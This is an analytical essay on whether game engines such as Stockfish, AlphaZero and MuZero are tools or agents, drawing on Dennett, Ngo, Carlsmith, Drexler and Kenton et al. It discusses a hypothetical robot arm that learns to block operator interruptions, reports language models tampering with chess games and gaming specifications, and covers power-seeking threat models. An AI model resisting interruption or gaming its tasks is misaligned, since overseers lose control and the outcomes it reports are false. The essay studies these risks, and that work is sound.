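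The rate controller supports the point about speed, since no video service could wait for a person to approve every frame. But rate control was automated for that reason long before MuZero, so the learned controller replaced handwritten code without removing any human veto. The tree search was removed, however, because it was too slow to run for every frame.

The case gives only limited support to the argument about intelligence. The controller learned by trying out settings rather than by imitating examples, and it beat rules that experts had refined for years. But Mandhane and colleagues mention an earlier VP9 controller that learned by imitation and do not compare theirs with it, so their results don't show that learning by acting was better than learning from examples.

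Gwern suggests in passing that agents also tend to gain more agency, which fits MuZero's later use in video compression. A year after the first announcement, DeepMind had extended MuZero's role from setting the QP to grouping frames. Handwritten code had previously made both kinds of decision, so MuZero's larger role did not take any decisions away from people.

YouTube's recommendation system is a better example for Gwern's argument than the rate controller, because it plans for its effects on people rather than on later video frames. YouTube's earlier system predicted the next video a user would watch. Its replacement was trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Its output is still formally advice, however, because users can decline to watch.

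Gwern raises a similar doubt about Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and the service then receives data about the traffic it helped create. If nearly everyone follows a program's advice without checking it, the freedom to ignore that advice offers little protection.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, and cites Eric Drexler's opposing 2019 argument that narrow tools would outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency. The rate controller fits Drexler's view at least as well as Gwern's, because it does one narrow job inside a larger program that people designed.

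## What the search can represent and act on

A search chooses only among the actions it is given, and it can rank one above another only if its model predicts different results for them. AlphaZero can only choose a legal move. YouTube's rate controller acts without anyone's approval, but it can only choose a number from 0 to 255. Limits like these support the third of the five reasons, that an engine's subject is confined.

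### A claim about AlphaGo Zero

Eigil Rischel made a bold version of this argument in an online discussion, claiming that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero turn the world into computing hardware to improve its Go, even if certain Go moves could manipulate people into helping. He reasoned that training pulls the program towards perfect Go, not towards moves that would lead to better Go in the future. It also has no way to learn that people exist or that it runs on a computer, because its search contains only the rules of Go.

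One person agreed, provided the program has no model of itself or of the outside world. They considered it safe to ask for the best move in a given tree, but dangerous to ask for the best move given that a man in the next room hates computers and will try to switch the program off, or given that more computing power would help but people would refuse to provide it.

Another respondent broadly agreed but suggested that training might produce a learned optimiser inside the network whose aims extend into the world. They had once accepted Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents, but no longer thought it predicted how real systems behave.

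### AlphaZero: confined by its code

AlphaZero's possible actions are easy to list. According to Silver and colleagues, its output for chess covers 4,672 moves, 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece might move from. Those 73 are 56 moves along a line or diagonal, eight knight moves and nine pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen.

The network's input is just as limited, consisting of 119 grids of 64 squares, or 7,616 numbers. If these numbers are all the same in two games, the network gives the same probabilities and value in both, whoever the opponent is. A slower computer could still change AlphaZero's move by allowing fewer simulations, but the search tree doesn't represent the computer's speed.

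More computing power makes the tree larger but doesn't add any new kind of thing to it. If the search uses the exact rules, it gets closer to minimax as the tree grows, so its limit is perfect chess. Rischel argued the same for Go.

He is also right about future play. A self-play move affects later versions of the network because the game becomes training data, but the search evaluates the move only by the expected result of the current game. Even when AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the current best, it rejected any that did not play well enough, whether or not that network would have led to stronger successors.

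Grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and changed some of their own choices as a result. This influence could not feed back into the program, because its training games contained no people and its reward did not depend on them. The original AlphaGo was slightly different because it learned from human games, so its training data included evidence of how people play Go.

A learned optimiser inside the network would face the same limits. It might evaluate chess positions by an unintended criterion, but it would receive only board positions and could affect anything outside the program only through chess moves. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, mentions a familiar worst case in which a superintelligent system infers a great deal about the world from minimal information. Restricting the inputs does not by itself rule this out for a network of unlimited size. But AlphaZero's training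 gives no reason to expect it, because knowing about people would not help the network predict the results of games against itself.

AlphaZero can only play by the rules as programmed, which may differ from chess as people understand it. If a bug scored some harmless position as a win for White, self-play would train the program to aim for that position, even if the program had no concept of a bug.

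### MuZero: confined by its surroundings

In chess, MuZero is nearly as confined as AlphaZero. It observes only board positions, and the environment accepts only legal moves. Its search can continue through impossible positions, but these contain no more information about the outside world than possible ones do.

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero is confined by something other than the model in its search. Its hidden state can keep anything in the observations that helps to predict rewards, values and the search's choices. Under value equivalence, a model can leave out people walking past in the background, but only as long as they don't affect the reward.

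In an invented example, engineers train MuZero to sort parts with a robot arm, giving it 1 point per part, and the camera also shows the door of the room. The arm earns an average of 30 points over the next minute when the door is closed. The average falls to 12 when the door is open, because an operator is often about to pause the arm. If the door is open a tenth of the time, a network that ignores it does best by always predicting the overall average of 28.2, which adds 29.2 to its mean squared error. A network that records whether the door is open avoids that added error, so training favours recording it.

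Suppose the arm can reach the door, and pushing it shut takes time in which the arm could have earned 3 points by sorting. If the arm bumped the door shut a few times during training and the operator then stayed out, the model may learn to predict 27 points for pushing and 12 for continuing to sort. The search will then choose to push. To make it harder for someone to intervene, the search only needs a connection between part of the picture, an available movement and the points that follow, not a concept of an operator or of being switched off.

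The discount determines how far ahead such effects can matter. With the 0.997 used for Atari games, a reward 1,000 decisions ahead counts for only 5 percent of its full value. In the Atari tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero made a decision every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so 1,000 decisions take just over a minute. The engineers chose this discount and could choose one that gives more weight to the distant future.

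For a system like MuZero to model its operators and act on the model, several conditions would have to hold together:

| Condition | MuZero in chess | YouTube's rate controller | The robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observations show what operators do | No | Only the target bitrate they set | Yes, through the door |
| The reward depends on what operators do | No | Only through the target | Yes, because a pause stops the points |
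| The training data contain such situations | No | Only different targets | Yes |
| An action affects the operators, and its effect appears in the training data | No | No | Yes, after the accidental pushes |

A robot arm's few possible movements may look harmless, but what they can affect depends on what is within reach. Engineers could keep the search from acting on the door by moving the arm away from it, cropping it out of the picture, or excluding interrupted runs from the training data so that an open door no longer predicts a lower score. AlphaZero needs no such precautions because its search cannot represent a door.

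### The learner, the player and the product

Some people disagree about whether AlphaZero is a tool because they use the name for different things. A learning system plays games, stores them and adjusts the network. It produces a frozen player, which consists of the trained network and its search. Someone then puts that player into a product, such as an analysis website, tournament software or a video encoder.

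The learner gathers its own data by acting. AlphaZero used thousands of chips to play games and 64 to train the network on them. MuZero kept its latest million board games and gave the game-playing program a new version of the network after every 1,000 training steps.

The player does not learn once it is frozen, so AlphaZero learned nothing from its matches with Stockfish. As with a classical engine, the product built around the player determines whether anyone reviews its choice before it takes effect.

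Drexler distinguishes between the developers, the reinforcement learning system and the agent it trains. He argues that the learning system uses resources to run games for training, and that rewards are signals for adjusting a network, not something the system collects. As evidence, he cites DeepMind's work on training one agent to play several Atari games. The researchers could not simply add up the scores and had to keep rescaling the rewards to get a useful training signal from each game.

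This is a good reason not to assume that a program trained with rewards wants rewards, but we can't predict from it what the trained player will do. The robot arm would push the door shut even if nobody said it wanted points.

The levels can also merge. If the arm retrained itself every night on the day's work and used the new network in the morning, its pushes would become training data without anyone checking the result. Drexler accepts that merging the levels can be dangerous. He imagines a reinforcement learning system with full internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid.

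For machines such as self-driving cars, he prefers to keep the levels separate. Many cars collect experience, and developers use it to train a new version centrally, which they test before release. Central training is also practical because a thousand cars can collect a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler argues more broadly that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from many services with limited tasks, without building a single agent that pursues an open-ended goal. Developing new services would be one of the services.

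He discusses a chess example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that seems to contradict Rischel. Minsky observed that an enormous subgoal, such as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, can serve even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea, arguing that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to preserve itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources.

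Drexler replies that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has to translate the sentence it is given, and taking over a data centre would take longer than the task allows. He adds that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, as Bostrom also argued, a highly intelligent system can have a bounded task. Training can then penalise actions, and even planning, that do not contribute to that task.

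Minsky's example and Rischel's claim are compatible because they concern different tasks. Minsky imagined a system whose plans could include anything that would improve its chess. AlphaZero's task is to find a good move in a tree of chess positions, using the computer and time it has. A system that works on a narrow subject can therefore still be unsafe if it can plan in the wider world.

Drexler also doubts that a system must be ignorant of the world to be safe, the condition given in the first reply to Rischel. On this view, safety depends on the task for which a system uses its knowledge. Good translation, for example, requires knowledge of sport, science and human motives, but the output is still a text in another language. Google had trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and its internal representations depended more on a sentence's meaning than on its language.

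This is a reasonable account of translation, but it offers a weaker guarantee than AlphaZero's code, which makes planning outside chess impossible. A translation system with broad knowledge stays on its task because of how people trained it and what they connected it to. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same kind of knowledge would be very risky in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraints.

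### Models of more than one game

MuZero learned a separate model for each game. General world models, a newer kind of learned model, cover a far wider range of situations. DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates an environment from a written description and lets a user move around in it. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, reports that the model produces 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. Users can also change the world with further text while it runs, for example to see what would have happened under different conditions.

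DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to *世界模型* (2026), an overview of world models in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes worlds with moving water, colliding objects and characters who walk and speak. The model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. Objects can change or drift, and it still has difficulty with several independent agents in a shared environment.

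World models such as Genie 3 can represent people, which AlphaZero's model cannot, but they do not choose actions. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Google tested Genie 3 with SIMA, a program that carries out tasks in virtual worlds. SIMA pursued the goal, and Genie 3 only simulated the results of its actions. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) considers it a major advantage to separate how the world works from what to do, because people can reuse a model by changing the goal.

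MuZero's model is much harder to reuse. If the robot arm has learned to sort parts by size, its hidden states may leave out colour, and engineers would then have to retrain it to sort by colour. This also limits how much information about the room the model contains. A general world model is not trained for a particular reward, so it may already represent the door, the operator and the switch when someone connects it to a planner.

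Developers are starting to make such connections. In one of DeepMind's experiments, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a robot, and Genie 4 simulates the steps. 科技日报 reports that in October 2026 AMI Labs raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 percent by using a world model that works at several levels of detail. A maze is still a narrow domain, and Genie 4's simulations are too short to be a good basis for long plans. But these limits are not built into the method the way the rules of chess are built into AlphaZero's search.

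### Language models told to win at chess

A program that plays chess can sometimes also act outside the game. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes a study in which Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, had language models play against Stockfish. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tampered with the game instead of trying to win on the board.

Stockfish and the language models had the same goal in these games, but Stockfish could only return a move. The language models could do more than submit moves, and they had learned about computers as well as chess from their training text. In the second reply to Rischel, the possible danger was a hidden optimiser inside the network, but in these games ordinary access and general knowledge were enough to create a danger.

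The models in that study are now old, but newer models still show the behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action could earn a high score. Five of the settings did not involve writing code. Every model took such actions at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often.

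Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason substantially increased the rate of exploits. Measures applied while the models were working reduced the exploits but did not eliminate them. The increase counts against relying on training alone to keep a system on its task, as Drexler's argument partly does, because the training may reward the unintended action. Game programs trained by reinforcement learning exploit loopholes too. The first adversary against KataGo won by getting it to pass at the wrong moment, but it did so with legal moves in a game of Go.

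## Definitions of agency applied to these systems

The language models that tampered with their games against Stockfish are easy to think of as agents, but Stockfish itself is harder to classify. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents depends on what happens to a program's answer. Other definitions depend on how people predict the program, on what it computes, or on whether it would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. The definitions give different answers about classical engines, AlphaZero and MuZero, and under one of them a frozen MuZero is less of an agent than Stockfish.

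### Predicting a program from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to speak of a machine's beliefs and goals. According to Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, an opponent can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways:

- From the physical stance, the opponent traces the machine's electrical states using the laws of nature.
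- From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine works as designed.
- From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, and works out the most rational move.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. He called anything that people can predict from the intentional stance an intentional system. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs, because the predictions stay the same if we speak of stored information instead. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

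Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero all qualify as agents under this definition when they play chess. Someone who sees that White has a simple forced win can predict that an engine playing White will win, without knowing whether people wrote its evaluation or its rules. Replacing these with learned versions, as DeepMind did, therefore doesn't affect whether the system qualifies.

Predicting AlphaZero's moves from a goal depends on assuming the right one. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess, including one where players may capture their own pieces. In that variant, it occasionally captured its own queen for no good reason, mostly in positions it was already winning. Its training gave it no incentive to win quickly, so an opponent who assumed it preferred a quick win would have predicted some of its moves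 wrongly.

Dennett also warned that these predictions fail where the design is weak. Anyone who assumed KataGo would find the best move would have predicted that it would save its ring of stones. Kellin Pelrine studied how it had failed before, predicted that it would not save them, and beat it.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raises a more basic objection, that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. In chess we know them from the rules, but for a very large network trained on many kinds of data, the goals are what we want to find out.

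### Six criteria for goal-directed behaviour

Ngo instead asks what a system computes. He lists six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The ratings here are for a chess engine with a tree search:

| Ability | Meaning | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None, since the search contains only positions and moves |
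| Planning | It considers many sequences of behaviour, including long ones | High, but only for chess moves |
| Consequentialism | It chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | High |
| Scale | Its choices take account of distant and long-term effects | Very low, since nothing after the game counts |
| Coherence | The whole system works towards the plan it rates best | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans when circumstances change | High within a game, since it searches again after every reply |

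The ratings are almost the same for all three programs. Coherence may be slightly lower for a learned network, because Leela's move probabilities sometimes rank one move highest while its value estimates rank another highest. A classical engine is less flexible while it follows an opening book. MuZero could score higher on scale if people trained it in a wider environment, since its environment limits it more than its code does.

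For comparison, Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of the six abilities, and that a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes drivers around traffic. A chess engine is therefore more goal-directed, at least in planning, than a GPS navigator, which is Karnofsky's standard example of a tool.

Ngo also separates the objective a system was designed or selected to meet from any goal of its own. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, although no insect understands the result. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. AlphaZero is less clear, because its search compares moves by their expected result. But that result is only a number, and the program has no concept of what a game of chess is.

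### Planning without strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses two properties that are useful here. A system is an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives and carries them out. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

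Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. Thermostats and forest fires don't qualify, because nothing they do is close enough to planning. His definition doesn't require a system to keep learning or to have goals that outlast its current task. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify, so an engine on an analysis website can be both a tool by Karnofsky's definition and an agentic planner by Carlsmith's.

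Carlsmith excludes a system that only produces plans, such as a language model that writes a business plan on request but doesn't use it to choose its own outputs. A chess engine, by contrast, uses the line of play it finds to choose its move. Carlsmith doesn't mention Stockfish, but alpha-beta search also compares sequences of actions by their results, so Stockfish should qualify for the same reason as AlphaZero.

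None of these programs has strategic awareness. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo's models are limited to the Go board, and the chess programs' models are limited to the chessboard.

Networks that act without a tree search are harder to classify. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its actions. The same question applies to YouTube's rate controller, which appears to choose settings from its policy network alone. Researchers found look-ahead inside Leela's network, so a program with no search in its code may still be able to plan.

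### Selecting a move and steering a game

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thinks people confuse two kinds of optimisation, which he calls selection and control (*Selection vs Control*, 2019). A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and return the best, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path, and every turn affects which turns are possible later.

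Demski thinks a chess program both steers one real game, in which it cannot take back a move, and chooses each move by selecting among many that it tries in its search. He considers such a controller clearly agent-like, but suspects that agency begins with simpler controllers that do not search at all.

The distinction between selection and control helps explain why the same program can seem like a tool in one setting and an agent in another. On an analysis website, Stockfish only selects, because the user decides what happens next. In a tournament it also controls, because the moves it selects are played. The rate controller controls video encoding, and each setting affects the bits left for later frames, but no programmed search selects that setting. AlphaTensor is closer to pure selection, since a failed attempt at a multiplication method only uses computing time.

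A search chooses moves using only its model's predictions, but the controller's success depends on what happens in the real environment. This difference matters more for MuZero than for AlphaZero, because MuZero's model can be wrong about which situation follows a move as well as about that situation's value.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. Researchers can test by experiment whether a system meets this definition. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

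Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

and its chance by choosing left is 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to the left counts as an agent.

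To pass this test, a system must have a policy that would change if its moves had different consequences. Playing different moves in different positions is not enough, because a fixed policy already specifies a move for every position, just as a thermostat already has a response to every temperature.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

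### Changing the rule on stalemate

A change to the rules of chess shows how this definition applies to the three programs. In stalemate, the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, and the game is a draw. Suppose the stalemated player loses instead.

White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White's king has six legal moves. Five leave the pawn undefended, so Black can take it and draw. The sixth, to e6, protects the pawn and stalemates Black. Under the ordinary rules all six moves lead to a draw, but under the new rule moving to e6 wins immediately.

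To make stalemate a win in a classical engine, a programmer changes its result in the rules code. The search then finds the win by looking one move ahead. However, an engine that looks up this position in an old endgame table will still treat it as a draw, so someone must also switch off or rebuild the table.

The handwritten evaluation may mislead the engine in positions further from the end. Tomašev and colleagues studied this very rule change and estimated the value of each piece, in pawns, from AlphaZero's games:

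| Rule | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalemate is a draw | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |

A rook is worth 0.63 more than five pawns with the first set of values and 0.24 less with the second. All the pieces lose value relative to the pawn, presumably because a single extra pawn now wins more endgames. An engine with the old weights would make some bad exchanges even though its rules were correct.

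AlphaZero's search adapts in the same way once a programmer edits the rules code. When a simulation reaches the stalemate, the program uses the new result, +1, instead of the network's estimate. If the network gives all six moves the same prior, the other five moves have an average value of 0, and c is 1.25 in the selection rule, about 775 of 800 simulations go to the winning move.

The network does not adapt until someone retrains it. If the search stops several moves before a stalemate, the network still gives roughly 0 for an ending that White can now win. AlphaZero might therefore avoid an exchange that leads to a won game.

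Tomašev and colleagues trained new networks from scratch for every rule change, so their study doesn't measure how the old network would have played, but it does suggest where that network would be wrong. Their measure of how much opening choices differed from those in ordinary chess was 2.6 for the changed stalemate rule and 24.2 for a variant where pawns can move sideways. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, concluded that the stalemate change has little effect on openings and middlegames and mainly affects certain endgames.

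Under the new rule, 37.2 percent of the games that the retrained AlphaZero played to a win ended in stalemate. The team considers this figure inflated, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Both results earned the same reward, so training did not favor checkmate, the result a chess player would expect.

MuZero's search contains no rules code for a programmer to edit. If someone changes the program that runs the real game so that moving the king to e6 wins, a frozen MuZero's model still predicts a value near 0 after that move. All six moves look equally good, so MuZero finds the win only by luck. Even if it plays the move and the game program reports a victory, the network doesn't change, so MuZero may miss the same win in the next game.

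Further training corrects this without anyone writing the new rule into MuZero. The correction is gradual if the stored games include some played under the old rule. If a fifth of the stored examples of this stalemate come from games under the new rule, the estimate that minimises the squared error is 0.2. This estimate approaches 1 as new games replace the old ones.

Experiments on other games suggest that a frozen network can cope with some changes. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved AlphaZero-style networks to games with different boards, pieces or victory conditions in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, and some played successfully without further training. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that the skills of model-free Atari programs also carried over surprisingly well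 to altered versions of their games, though most versions still required additional learning. Such success does not meet the definition in *Discovering Agents*, because the old policy may happen to work in the new game.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the definitions to frozen players in chess, except in its last row:

| Definition | Classical engine | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
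| Dennett: goals predict its behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ngo: six abilities | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Carlsmith: agentic planning | Probably. He does not discuss it, but it chooses moves by comparing their consequences. | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith: strategic awareness | No | No | No |
| Demski: selection | Yes | Yes | Yes, among results that its model predicts |
| Demski: control | Disputed. It steers a game only if someone or something plays its moves. | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed, for the same reason |
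| Kenton and colleagues: the player alone | Disputed. Its search adapts, but only after a person edits the rules. | Disputed. Its search adapts after the same edit, but its network does not. | No. Its model keeps predicting the old result. |
| Kenton and colleagues: the player with the process that made it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disputed cells for Kenton and colleagues' definition depend on whether editing the rules gives the engine new information or creates a new engine. The edit resembles telling the mouse where the cheese is, because the same search code chooses different moves once it has the new rule. It also resembles redesigning the thermostat, because the engine has no other way to get the new rule. The first comparison seems better for the search, which works out the consequences of whatever rules it receives. It is less convincing for the evaluation, which keeps its old weights.

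By this definition, replacing the exact rules with a learned model made the trained player, with its weights frozen, less of an agent and made the training process more independent of people. When a rule changes, a programmer has to add the new rule to a classical engine and perhaps retune its weights, while MuZero's training process needs only the results of new games to adapt.

### Whether the label matters

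One objection to these definitions is that agency is a matter of degree or a choice of description, so there may be no fact about whether AlphaZero is an agent. The abilities in Ngo's definition come in degrees, and Dennett says that we can change stances at will. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a researcher includes.

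The objection is largely right about the word, but some descriptions still lead to false conclusions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system with two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each action. The actor relies on these predictions, and the critic's only objective is to make them accurate. If a researcher treats the critic as the only agent, the analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when the two parts together choose actions that increase it.

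Arguments about dangerous AI also depend on specific properties. Carlsmith chose agentic planning and strategic awareness because his argument depends on them. He argues that capable planners will often have reason to seek power, since power helps with many objectives. This reasoning applies only to a system that plans and whose models represent what power would do. AlphaZero plans, but its search cannot represent a source of power such as a faster computer, so the argument does not apply to it even if we call it an agent.

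The same kind of test applies to the robot arm that learned to push a door shut. Engineers could change the room so that closing the door no longer prevented interruptions, then retrain the arm. If it stopped pushing the door, that would be good evidence that the arm had learned to push because pushing prevented interruptions. Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of test for goal-directed influence, and the engineers could run it without deciding whether the arm was an agent.

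Carlsmith warns that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely reasons his argument might mislead. Ngo adds that an AI system could gain power without aiming for it, because people give it power. His example is a program that trades shares very well without understanding how its trades affect society.
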